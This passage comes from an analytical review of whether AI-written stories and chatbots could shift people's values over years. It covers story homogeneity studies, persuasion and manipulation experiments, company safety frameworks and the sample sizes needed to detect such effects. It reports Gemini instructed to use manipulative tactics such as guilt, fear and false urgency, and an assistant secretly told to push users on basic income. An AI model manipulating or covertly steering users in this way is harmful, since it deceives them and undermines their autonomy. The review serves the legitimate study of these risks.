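The formula assumes that every month adds the same amount, that all the stories push in the same direction, and that every part of a change fades at the same steady rate. The last assumption is especially important. Suppose that 90% of each month's effect fades with a monthly retention of 0.4 and the other 10% is permanent. A trial that measured people again after a month would find overall retention of 0.46, which gives an eventual total of 1.9*e* in the formula. After ten years of viewing, the real total would be 13.5*e* and still rising. Studies with short follow-ups would almost entirely miss the permanent part, because a tenth of a small effect is very hard to detect.

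The formula could fail in this way for childhood exposure. If children keep what they absorb, *r* is close to 1 and the monthly effects add up to nearly 120*e* over ten years. The Italians who got Mediaset before the age of 10 still voted differently decades later, which fits that idea. But parents, schools and friends also shape children every day, often in other directions, and no study described here measured how much children retain from month to month.

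Repetition could raise or lower the total. A familiar theme may remind people of earlier stories and slow the fading, or it may bore them, so that the fiftieth drama about a happy small family adds nothing. The sixteen hours of *Musekeweya* had no obviously larger effect than the two hours of *Tamapendo*, which is weak evidence for boredom. A sleeper effect would mean that *r* was above 1 for a while, so the change in people's views would grow. This growth can't continue indefinitely, and Appel and Richter expect it to start when people forget the source and to level off later.

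Social reinforcement could make a temporary change last. Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in public behaviour, such as going to church or to a bar, were more likely to persist than changes in private opinions. Someone who joins a church after watching a drama about faith will meet people who expect to see her next Sunday, even if she has forgotten the drama. But Vaisey and Kiley also note that if ordinary changes in people's social circles do permanently alter their attitudes, they do so too rarely to detect on most subjects.

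Some decisions also outlast the attitude that led to them. After a year of watching novelas with childless heroines, a Brazilian woman might have decided at 38 not to have another child. If she felt differently at 45, it was probably too late, and her children would still have grown up in a small family.

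## What AI-written stories contain and how readers respond

Small monthly effects add up over years only if the stories mostly shift readers' values in the same direction. Stories by thousands of human writers often influence readers in opposing directions, but stories from a few AI models might not. There is good evidence that AI stories resemble one another, but there is much less research on whether they also favour the same values.

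### Sameness and lean

Suppose researchers score stories on how they portray large families, from −10 (always miserable) to +10 (always happy). Human stories cover the whole scale and average 0. If one model's stories all score between −1 and +1, they are very alike but lean neither way. If a second model's stories range from −4 to +10 and average +3, they are fairly varied but lean towards portraying large families as happy.

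The first model shows narrative homogeneity, the tendency of stories from AI models to resemble one another more than human stories do. Only the second model would push a whole population in one direction, but the first could still affect values through the kind of mainstreaming that Gerbner described. People who used to read stories from either end of the scale would now read stories from the middle, and their views might move closer together.

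### Close to the average human story

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) reports the most direct test of homogeneity. It used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and others reply with stories, along with popular human replies of 200 to 300 words. Ten AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote two stories for every prompt. People then looked at 100 sets of three stories and judged which of two stories was closer to the third in plot and themes. An automated method, which agreed with them 82% of the time, judged about 53,000 sets.

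When a human story and an AI story were compared with a third story by an AI model, the human story was closer to the third only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. If human and AI stories were alike and equally varied, the human story would be closer about half the time. More surprisingly, the human story was closer only 31% of the time when the third story was also by a human.

This makes sense if human stories scatter in all directions around a typical plot and AI stories sit near the centre. On average, the squared distance between two random human stories would then be twice the squared distance from a human story to the centre, so a story at the centre would usually match any one human story more closely than another human story does. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly conclude that leading models converge on a generic "mean" story. The close match is some evidence against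 a strong lean in AI plots, because plots that leaned far from human fiction wouldn't match it so well. But a comparison of whole plots could easily miss a lean on one subject, such as family size.

Stories were alike even when different models wrote them. Given an AI story, the human judges chose another model's story over a human one as more similar 91% of the time, though this figure comes from only 28 trios. Since a single human author also repeats herself, this result helps show that the similarity isn't just a result of comparing one model with many authors. That comparison is still the right one for measuring what audiences would lose if a few models replaced thousands of writers.

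Even when the researchers showed models all the earlier AI stories in their group and told them to write something as different as possible, the results still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories.

### What training does to conflict

Some of the sameness comes from how companies train their models. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through, along with 330 stories from a writing workshop project and a self-publishing site, and had four versions of an open model, OLMo 32B, finish them. The first version had been trained only to predict text. The others had also gone through successive stages of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. A classifier then labelled the main emotion in each sentence of the new and original endings.

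| Share of sentences in endings to *New Yorker* stories | Human authors | Model before post-training | Model after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Before post-training, the model put more conflict into its stories than people do, and afterwards it put in much less. Sadness and warmth changed comparatively little. The fully trained model wrote in almost the same style regardless of the kind of story it was finishing. Conflict and surprise fell similarly in three other model families.

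Less conflict could change the values a story conveys, though it isn't a value itself. A drama about a daughter who defies her father needs a quarrel. If the model cuts the quarrel short, the story may suggest that good families settle things calmly, or that defiance is pointless. The story may also be less persuasive. Bandura thought viewers learned most from characters who struggle before they change, and a character who faces little conflict has little to struggle with. Counting emotions can't show which of these effects occurs, and Li and colleagues didn't test the endings on readers.

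AI-assisted work may have the same problem. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI help improved people's individual stories but made them more alike. China's AI dramas may therefore be less varied than the number of human writers behind them suggests.

### Heroes, powers and tidy endings

In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined Chinese web fiction, which they say has nearly a billion readers. They described its plots using 34 kinds of step, adapted from the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp's scheme for folk tales. They gave three models the same opening, in which a hero loses his memory, and had each continue it five times. All five continuations by Doubao, a Chinese model, began with the same three steps, and only the fourth step varied. In the last three, a benefactor appears, the hero responds and he gains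 a new power. All five continuations by DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, included a victory or a defeat.

That is only one opening, and no human writers continued it for comparison. Human web novels are formulaic too, and readers even have a name for the benefactor's gift, the "golden finger". Readers might learn from a plot like this that success comes more from luck than effort. But if the models learned the plot from popular novels, replacing those novels with AI versions would hardly change what readers learn.

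AI and human stories differ more clearly in their characters. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 200 human stories with those of 4,400 stories by eight small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini. The AI protagonists were more often stock types and more often changed during the story. Most AI stories settled every question about the protagonist by the end, while most human stories left something open. The larger models wrote much the same kinds of characters as the smaller ones. The size of these differences is uncertain because an AI classifier sorted the characters, and the experts who checked it agreed with one another only moderately.

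A tidy ending could make a story more persuasive. A story that stops before we know whether a runaway daughter is happy teaches no clear lesson about running away. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Russell and colleagues that found AI stories explain their themes too much and tend to have neat, single-track plots. So AI stories may have clearer morals than human ones. But these studies didn't record what the morals were. Two models could both write tidy endings even if one always rewarded the daughter who leaves and the other the daughter who stays.

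### The nearest evidence of a lean in values

One study looked at the morals readers draw from stories, although people had written the plots. Readers can draw different morals from the same story. In Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a hard-working ant refuses to share its food, and one reader might conclude that hard work pays off while another might conclude that those who have plenty should share. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and had three people per language write a moral for each. They asked AI models to do the same while answering as a native speaker from the relevant country.

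The morals written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied less between languages than people's did. For one novel, "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals. The researchers also sorted the morals by the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory. The two models expressed security and benevolence more often than people did, and power, achievement and hedonism less often. People also mentioned security and benevolence often and power rarely, so the models exaggerated an existing consensus.

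The morals people wrote were also less likely to recommend anything. GPT-4o classified 36% of them as expressing none of the ten values, compared with under 3% of the models' morals. One person wrote, for example, "Fate always finds you." Yet when readers from the same 14 language groups chose between morals, they preferred GPT-4o's to those written by people. If readers like conventional lessons, a platform that promotes whatever is popular could make AI fiction even more conventional.

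This is weak evidence about AI fiction because AI models did the sorting, there were only 14 plots, and a model that reads security into someone else's novel might not write stories about security. But if its own stories had the same pattern, they would emphasise values most people already hold. A person who cares unusually strongly about pleasure or ambition would find fewer stories that reflect her values.

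Models show a political lean when researchers ask for their opinions. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested was economically left-wing and socially liberal on the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) notes that many other studies agree, but that many use poor methods, such as multiple-choice questions. However, a model's opinions may not match its stories. A model could favour equality between men and women in a questionnaire and then write a romance in which the heroine gives up her job, because many romances end that way.

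There is strong evidence that AI-written stories resemble one another in plot and style, some evidence that they are calmer and tidier than human ones, and little evidence that they lean towards particular values.

### Do AI stories move readers?

Even an old model could write entertaining stories. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025) gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, and gave the same tasks to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5. Each of 380 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, read one of the 200 stories. Readers enjoyed the AI and student stories equally and found them equally original. The AI stories were slightly less absorbing, by 0.21 SD, apparently because they used fewer personal pronouns. The students used words like "I" and "me" about 13 times as often as ChatGPT. ChatGPT used about 50% more positive emotion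 words than the students.

Such a small gap in absorption is probably weak evidence about persuasion, because absorption explained hardly any of the advantage that stories had over other messages in Oschatz and Marker's review. Appel and colleagues didn't measure attitudes.

Chu and Liu studied persuasion more directly in three experiments published in 2024. They had ChatGPT write its own versions of stories that earlier researchers had used. Readers argued less against the AI versions than the originals in two experiments, and about equally against both in the third. They were less absorbed by the AI versions in one experiment and equally absorbed by both in the other two. Chu and Liu suggest that fluent, logical writing makes AI stories believable, but that a lack of lived experience limits them.

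Other researchers have tried using AI stories to improve relations between groups. *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?* reports that 321 American college students felt more warmly towards political opponents after listening to five AI-generated civic stories. The change was linked to emotional identification with characters from the other side, which fits the idea that liking a character makes a story more persuasive. But the study randomised only how descriptive and emotional the language was, and students who heard the more vivid versions changed their attitudes no more than the comparison group did. The evidence that vivid language adds little is therefore stronger than the evidence that the stories caused the change.

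In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with an American school district that was redrawing its school zones, a bitterly disputed subject. They used AI models to combine residents' comments into first-person stories. In an experiment, stories based mainly on experiences earned more respect and trust than stories based mainly on opinions. For instance, a parent's account of a long bus ride should earn more respect than the same parent's views on zoning. But people's positions on diversity in education didn't change, so a story can make readers think better of someone they disagree with without persuading them.

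### A letter from your future child

The most careful test of a personalised AI story found a similar gap between feelings and positions. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American parents to read a factual report about life in 2050, a letter that GPT-4 wrote as a stranger living then, or a letter written as their own child, by then grown up, which used the child's name, age, gender and home town. Each account described one future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't.

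Parents who read either letter felt more empathy for people living in 2050 than parents who read the report, but they didn't support climate policies more strongly. On a seven-point scale, the estimated differences in support were −0.01 for the stranger's letter and −0.05 for the child's, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Everyone also received a 50-cent bonus that they could donate to a tree-planting charity. The letters seemed to raise the share who donated by 3 or 4 percentage points, but the true effect could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of about 10 points. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's.

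One explanation is that the letters also made the good future seem less likely. A parent might care more about her daughter's life in 2050 but be less hopeful that a new policy would improve it. This explanation is tentative because it comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

All three groups read about the same futures, so the report may have changed some minds too, and the experiment shows only that the letters had little or no additional effect. The researchers also kept only the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, out of 2,422 who passed the quality checks. If the three groups started out equal in size, about 82% of the parents given the report stayed in the study, compared with about 62% of those given a letter. The parents who finished the letters may have already cared more about the climate, but that would make the letters look more effective than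 they were, so it can't easily explain why they failed to raise support for the policies.

In this experiment, the factual report seems to have held readers' attention better than a letter from their own child did. This also counts against the idea that people always prefer a story.

### What happens when readers know

People react differently to a story when they believe AI wrote it. In Chu and Liu's experiments, an AI label made readers less absorbed in the story and more inclined to argue back, and they agreed less with the beliefs in it. Appel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tanja Messingschlager and Markus Appel in which people read the same stories with different labels. The AI label lowered absorption in stories set in the present day by about 0.45 SD, twice the gap between stories by ChatGPT and stories by students. The label had a smaller effect on science fiction, perhaps because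 readers expect machines there.

An AI label seems to matter more than a fiction label, perhaps because readers assume that a machine can't know what grief or marriage is like. Without a label, readers in a study by Appel and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish ChatGPT's stories from the students', although heavy chatbot users did somewhat better.

China's rule that AI dramas must carry a label could therefore reduce their influence as well as inform viewers. But the experiments used short texts, when AI fiction was new. Someone who has followed a series for hundreds of episodes has probably stopped noticing the label, and may be too attached to the heroine to care about it. Researchers could test this by labelling a serial for half of its audience and checking whether the label still affects viewers after a month.

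These experiments also used old models. Appel and colleagues generated their stories with GPT-3.5 in September 2023. The letters and the school stories came from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are several generations behind current models. Thennal D K and Hatzel cite two 2026 studies in which evaluators often found stories by leading models more pleasing than human ones, so AI stories may no longer be less absorbing. But the sameness persisted in stories by models from late 2025 and early 2026.

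### What does AI authorship add?

AI could make entertainment more influential by making it cheaper, more plentiful, more personal or more interactive, or by having a few models produce a large share of it. The experiments described here don't show that any of these changes makes a story more influential.

AI makes stories cheaper to produce. Overney and colleagues spent about $250 on processing to turn 2,480 comments into 124 stories, or about $2 a story, although people also reviewed and edited them. With savings like that, a campaign could test hundreds of plots and promote the one that works best. But a story doesn't affect its reader more because it cost less to make. None of these experiments compared readers of a few AI stories with readers of many.

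In the one direct test of personalisation here, a letter from a parent's own child worked no better than a letter from a stranger. That is fairly strong evidence against simple personalisation, because few names matter more to a parent than their child's. It is weaker evidence against a system that has spent months learning which characters a viewer likes and which arguments she rejects, because such a system could change which character holds an opinion as well as the characters' names.

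The people in these experiments couldn't answer the characters or change the plot, so the results are weak evidence about role-play chat. A fair test would give two groups the same character, plot and opinions, then have one group read the story and the other play a part in it. Playing a part might persuade people more, because they would have to act on the character's values, or less, because they could change the story if they disliked where it was going.

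The strongest reason to expect AI authorship to matter is that leanings shared by a few models wouldn't cancel out the way different authors' leanings can. But so far, the evidence that models share plots and styles is stronger than the evidence that they share values.

An experiment could measure the effect on readers directly, without first analyzing what the stories contain. One group would read thirty stories by a single model, and the other would read thirty stories on the same subjects by thirty human authors. If the model's stories favor certain values, the two groups' average values should differ afterwards. If its stories only express middle-of-the-road values, the averages should match, but the first group's values should become less spread out. This narrowing would be hard to detect. If answers follow a bell curve, researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group to have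 an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in the standard deviation.

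## What persuasion tests of AI models measure and miss

Nearly all persuasion evaluations have an AI model talk to someone, but a model that writes a drama never talks to its audience. What these tests can show about AI entertainment depends on what they measure, how long the effects last, and how well a test conversation predicts everyday use.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation test

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments in which Google's AI lab tested its model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health.

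In the policy experiments, each person first rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then turned over six on-screen cards, all arguing for the same side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had secret instructions to win them over to one side. The researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone with the other half. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the policy again. They could also sign a petition and give part of their bonus payment to a fictional campaign group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented food supplements.

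The researchers measured propensity, or how often the model tried to manipulate people, separately from efficacy, or how well it succeeded. To measure propensity, they used another AI model to check Gemini's replies in the policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. They measured efficacy by how often people changed their beliefs or acted as the model wanted, compared with people who read the cards.

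More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. In the policy experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics over three times as often when told to, but it changed people's beliefs and behaviour about equally often with or without that instruction. People were less likely to change their minds in chats where Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt, though it may have done so mainly when someone was already resisting. They were more likely to change their minds in chats where it had disparaged a group of people. A company that only counted manipulative replies would therefore learn little about how many people a model was likely to sway.

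Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In one health comparison, people who chatted with a version not instructed to manipulate them were less likely to become surer of their choice than people who read the cards. The cards were one-sided too, so the chat may still have had an effect. The test measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, so a model that scored zero could still be as persuasive as the cards.

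Neither measure would work well on fiction. An AI judge that looked for appeals to fear would flag most thrillers but miss a gentle comedy in which the only unhappy characters have five children. The efficacy measure requires researchers to pick a belief in advance, and it records only what changes in one sitting. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test audio or video, effects on whole groups, companionship and romance, or AI-made material for influence campaigns. Much AI entertainment falls into those categories.

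### What the companies and the EU require

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion on a scale from low to critical, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting on their own. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

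A year later, OpenAI returned to the subject under the name "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company published the framework in May 2026 to meet a Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. That category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The company argues that monitoring models for manipulation after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

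Google does have a threshold, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025 and calls exploratory. Under the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. Google assesses new frontier models before their first public release, and later versions if they are much more capable. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study of 10,101 people as part of the work behind this threshold.

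Google also argues against very costly security for such a model, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for a campaign that people can see, but a change of a tenth of a standard deviation over several years would be harder to notice because it would be slow.

The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the Act and the voluntary Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its results, whereas their own test also counts failed attempts. In April 2024, Anthropic published research on measuring its models' persuasiveness.

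The two companies designed their rules mainly to stop deliberate steering. Google lists manipulation under misuse, and OpenAI's definition refers to "strategic distortion of human behavior". If a government used a model to script a thousand propaganda dramas, that would fit OpenAI's definition, and monitoring might catch the accounts it used. But if a model's romances happened to favour small families, nobody would be misusing it and there would be no campaign to find. Google's wording also leaves out people who watch a drama on television, because they aren't interacting with the model that wrote it.

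### How much is left after weeks or months

Google's test measures people right after the chat, so it can't show whether any change lasts. A few research teams have measured their participants again later.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In one of their three experiments, they questioned people again after a month, and 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

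Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed participants for longer in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI models changed people's views on British policies more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did. When the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. In an experiment on charitable giving, AI had raised more money than the canvassers, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

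These results most likely mean that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. If the effect faded at a steady rate, with only 40% surviving each month, 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months. The 2026 participants still showed a 1.9-point change, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3, though the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. Nobody has shown that the lasting effects of many conversations add up.

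A side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tracked the fading more closely. A chatbot quietly argued to some users that social media is good for mental health, and gave others a balanced account. The researchers paid both groups to raise the subject. While the instructions were active, the first group's views were 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than the second group's. The difference fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later, 0.06 SD after eight weeks, and 0.03 SD a week after that, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

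| Experiment | Time since the chat | Effect at first | Effect later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side experiment on social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 58% |
| *Levers*, GPT-4o | 1 month | – | – | 36% to 42% |
| Side experiment on social media | 8 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.06 SD | 35% |
| AI in the contest with debaters and canvassers | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |

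One small study seems to contradict this pattern. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5.

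When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and to 6.81 two weeks later, when 47 people answered again. Over the same two weeks, ratings of the acts that people had discussed with the neutral chatbot also fell by 0.17 points. That accounts for all of the growth in the effect reported in the paper's summary, and leaves a shift of about half a point that hadn't faded after two weeks.

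Even that shift may be partly a statistical artefact. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nothing has persuaded them, and the chatbot always pushed in that same direction, towards the middle. The comparison acts started near the middle of the scale, so their ratings would show much less of this effect. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the problem out, but with so few participants it remains a concern. The results also fall well short of the change in values that the title suggests, because the study measured judgements of particular acts, and people's views on how severely to punish those acts showed no consistent change.

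### Eight weeks with a covertly opinionated chatbot

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk with a model about the subject on which it was meant to change their minds. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

The researchers built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and image features, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. When a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, money or taxes, the assistant could add a sentence or two against the user's view, at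 most once per conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these groups, with 632 people, also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of basic income.

The covert version moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), about a tenth as much as the single open conversation, which moved them by 0.36 SD. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect came to 1 percentage point and the open effect to 21. The covert effect was only just statistically significant, with a margin of error from zero to 0.07 SD.

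The main obstacle was that basic income seldom came up. Five weeks in, the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of the people in the covert group. The researchers then gave everyone a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which raised the figure to 60%. But the assistant didn't always argue for its assigned side when it mentioned the subject. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which it did, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks.

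Basic income was also an easy subject to raise. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with its model Claude, from a week in September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

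Even at this low dose, the covert group was more likely than users of the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant felt biased (by about 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 SD, though they sent about as many messages as the others during the study. So a company that quietly slanted its chatbot might lose users and gain very little.

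The experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid participants for each week they had at least ten conversations, and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained. A company that trained a model to persuade could achieve more.

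### Did more exposure have a bigger effect?

For entertainment, the most important question is whether the experiment's effect grew over time. Velez and colleagues asked about basic income every week and found no clear difference between the groups at any point, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. They also used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to persuade them. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The effect was no larger for people with more predicted openings.

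The experiment was too small to detect the gradual build-up one would expect, so this result is weak evidence against it. If 1.2 conversations moved people by 0.034 SD and every conversation had the same effect, the most exposed third should have moved about 0.03 SD further than the least exposed third. With roughly 850 people in each third, counting those in the comparison groups, the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.09 SD. The weekly surveys have the same weakness. An effect that grew steadily to 0.034 SD by the eighth week would have been smaller than the margin of error in almost every survey.

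The results rule out a large effect from each conversation. If a brief aside had been as persuasive as an open argument, the most exposed people's views would have shifted much more than everyone else's. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on the people the assistant tried to persuade, even after adjusting for those it never tried to persuade.

One reason may be that the effect had mostly faded by the final survey. The covert version had an effect of 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.06 SD among those with an opening in the seven days before it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from other people. But the difference fits the rapid early fading in the other studies. Little can accumulate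 if an aside loses most of its effect within days and the next one comes six weeks later.

A daily drama would air 56 episodes in the time the chatbot made its case to each participant an average of 1.2 times. Each new episode might add nothing to the effect of the earlier ones, but this experiment can't show whether that's true, because hardly anyone heard the chatbot's case more than once.

### Do the tests underestimate stories?

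The evidence supports the claim that persuasion tests leave fiction out, but not the claim that AI's influence is greater than the tests suggest. People who say the tests miss slow influence through fiction may mean either one.

None of these experiments measured what happens when people follow AI-written stories for fun. Storytellers choose their subject, so they wouldn't be held back by a lack of openings, as the covert chatbot was. A chatbot has to wait for someone to ask about rent before it can mention basic income, but the writer of a family drama can put a happy couple with one child into every episode. The child also wouldn't seem like a digression, whereas a remark about government policy does when someone has asked for help with a budget.

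That only shows that stories could reach people more easily, not that they would persuade them. The tests give little reason to expect stories to be more persuasive than conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models one of eight strategies, and storytelling was less persuasive than supplying facts and evidence. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, so people who only read or watch may change their views less than people who can reply.

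In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the human persuaders how they had argued. Those who relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than the others. AI's advantage over debaters the researchers had coached disappeared when a model had to match the length and speed of a debater's messages. This limit cut the model's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

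However, these stories were told to win a political argument, often to a stranger who had just stated an opinion on the subject. While the results are good evidence about storytelling as a debating technique, they are weak evidence about entertainment.

Only one experiment has compared a standard test with weeks of ordinary use, and it found that the test overestimated AI's influence tenfold. This is a bigger problem for the claim that the tests underestimate that influence. Trials of stories have also found larger effects in the laboratory than in the field, though the gap is smaller. Anyone who thinks fiction is an exception needs evidence from fiction, and the lack of long enough tests isn't evidence of a large effect.

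A weak influence could matter more to a country than a strong one if it reached far more people. Suppose 1% of adults have a conversation in which an AI openly argues with them, and it moves them by 0.36 SD. The national average shifts by 0.0036 SD. If 30% of adults watch dramas that move them by 0.03 SD, the average shifts by 0.009 SD, two and a half times as much. A company that looked only at the effect per person would wrongly conclude that the conversations had more influence on the country. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. For dramas, that would mean counting the hours people spend on stories with a particular slant, as well as measuring how far one such story moves a viewer.

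Role-play chat is different because it is a conversation, so existing tests could cover it fairly easily. Google's experiments gave people a few turns with a chatbot they had no reason to care about, whereas Character.AI's users choose their characters and may spend hours a day with them. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD among those who didn't. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if attachment to a character makes its opinions more persuasive. A role-play character can also bring up a subject without seeming to digress, so it might be much less limited than the assistant was by a scarcity of chances to do so.

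## Whether influence over years can be measured

The smaller an effect is, the more people a study needs to tell it apart from chance. If AI dramas shift values by a few hundredths of a standard deviation, most studies of stories were far too small to find an effect of that size. A study of slow influence also has to keep people taking part for months or years.

### How many people would it take?

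Suppose researchers give one group a year of AI dramas with a certain lean and another group dramas without it, then compare their answers. Even if the dramas do nothing, the averages will differ slightly because the groups contain different people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* SDs at the usual 5% threshold, the study needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

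people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Asking people the same questions before the study starts greatly reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the difference between people already existed. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². At a correlation of .8, the study needs only 36% as many participants.

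| True effect | People per group, no earlier answers | Correlation of .6 | Correlation of .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 8,700 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 100,500 | 56,500 |

The middle row shows the shift that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks with a covertly opinionated chatbot. They had asked people about basic income six times beforehand, which roughly halved the margin of error, as quadrupling the sample would have. Even so, if the true effect is 0.034 SD, an experiment of that size would detect it less than half the time at the usual significance threshold.

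The longer a study runs, the less useful people's earlier answers are for predicting their later ones. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) asked people twice, a year apart, why they used AI, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of .75. Over five years the correlation might be closer to .6, and a study would then need nearly twice as many people as it would with a correlation of .8.

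Recruiting enough participants is also hard. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters and ended up with 3,160 participants. At that rate, filling two groups of 4,900 would take more than 15 million invitations.

### What else gets in the way

People drop out of long studies, and those who leave differ from those who stay. Suh and colleagues followed up 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment on AI use, and 114 answered a year later. Those 114 were older and less impulsive than the people who didn't answer, and fewer of them had reported a mental-health condition (47%, compared with 74%). If a study lost people at the same rate every year, fewer than half would remain after three years.

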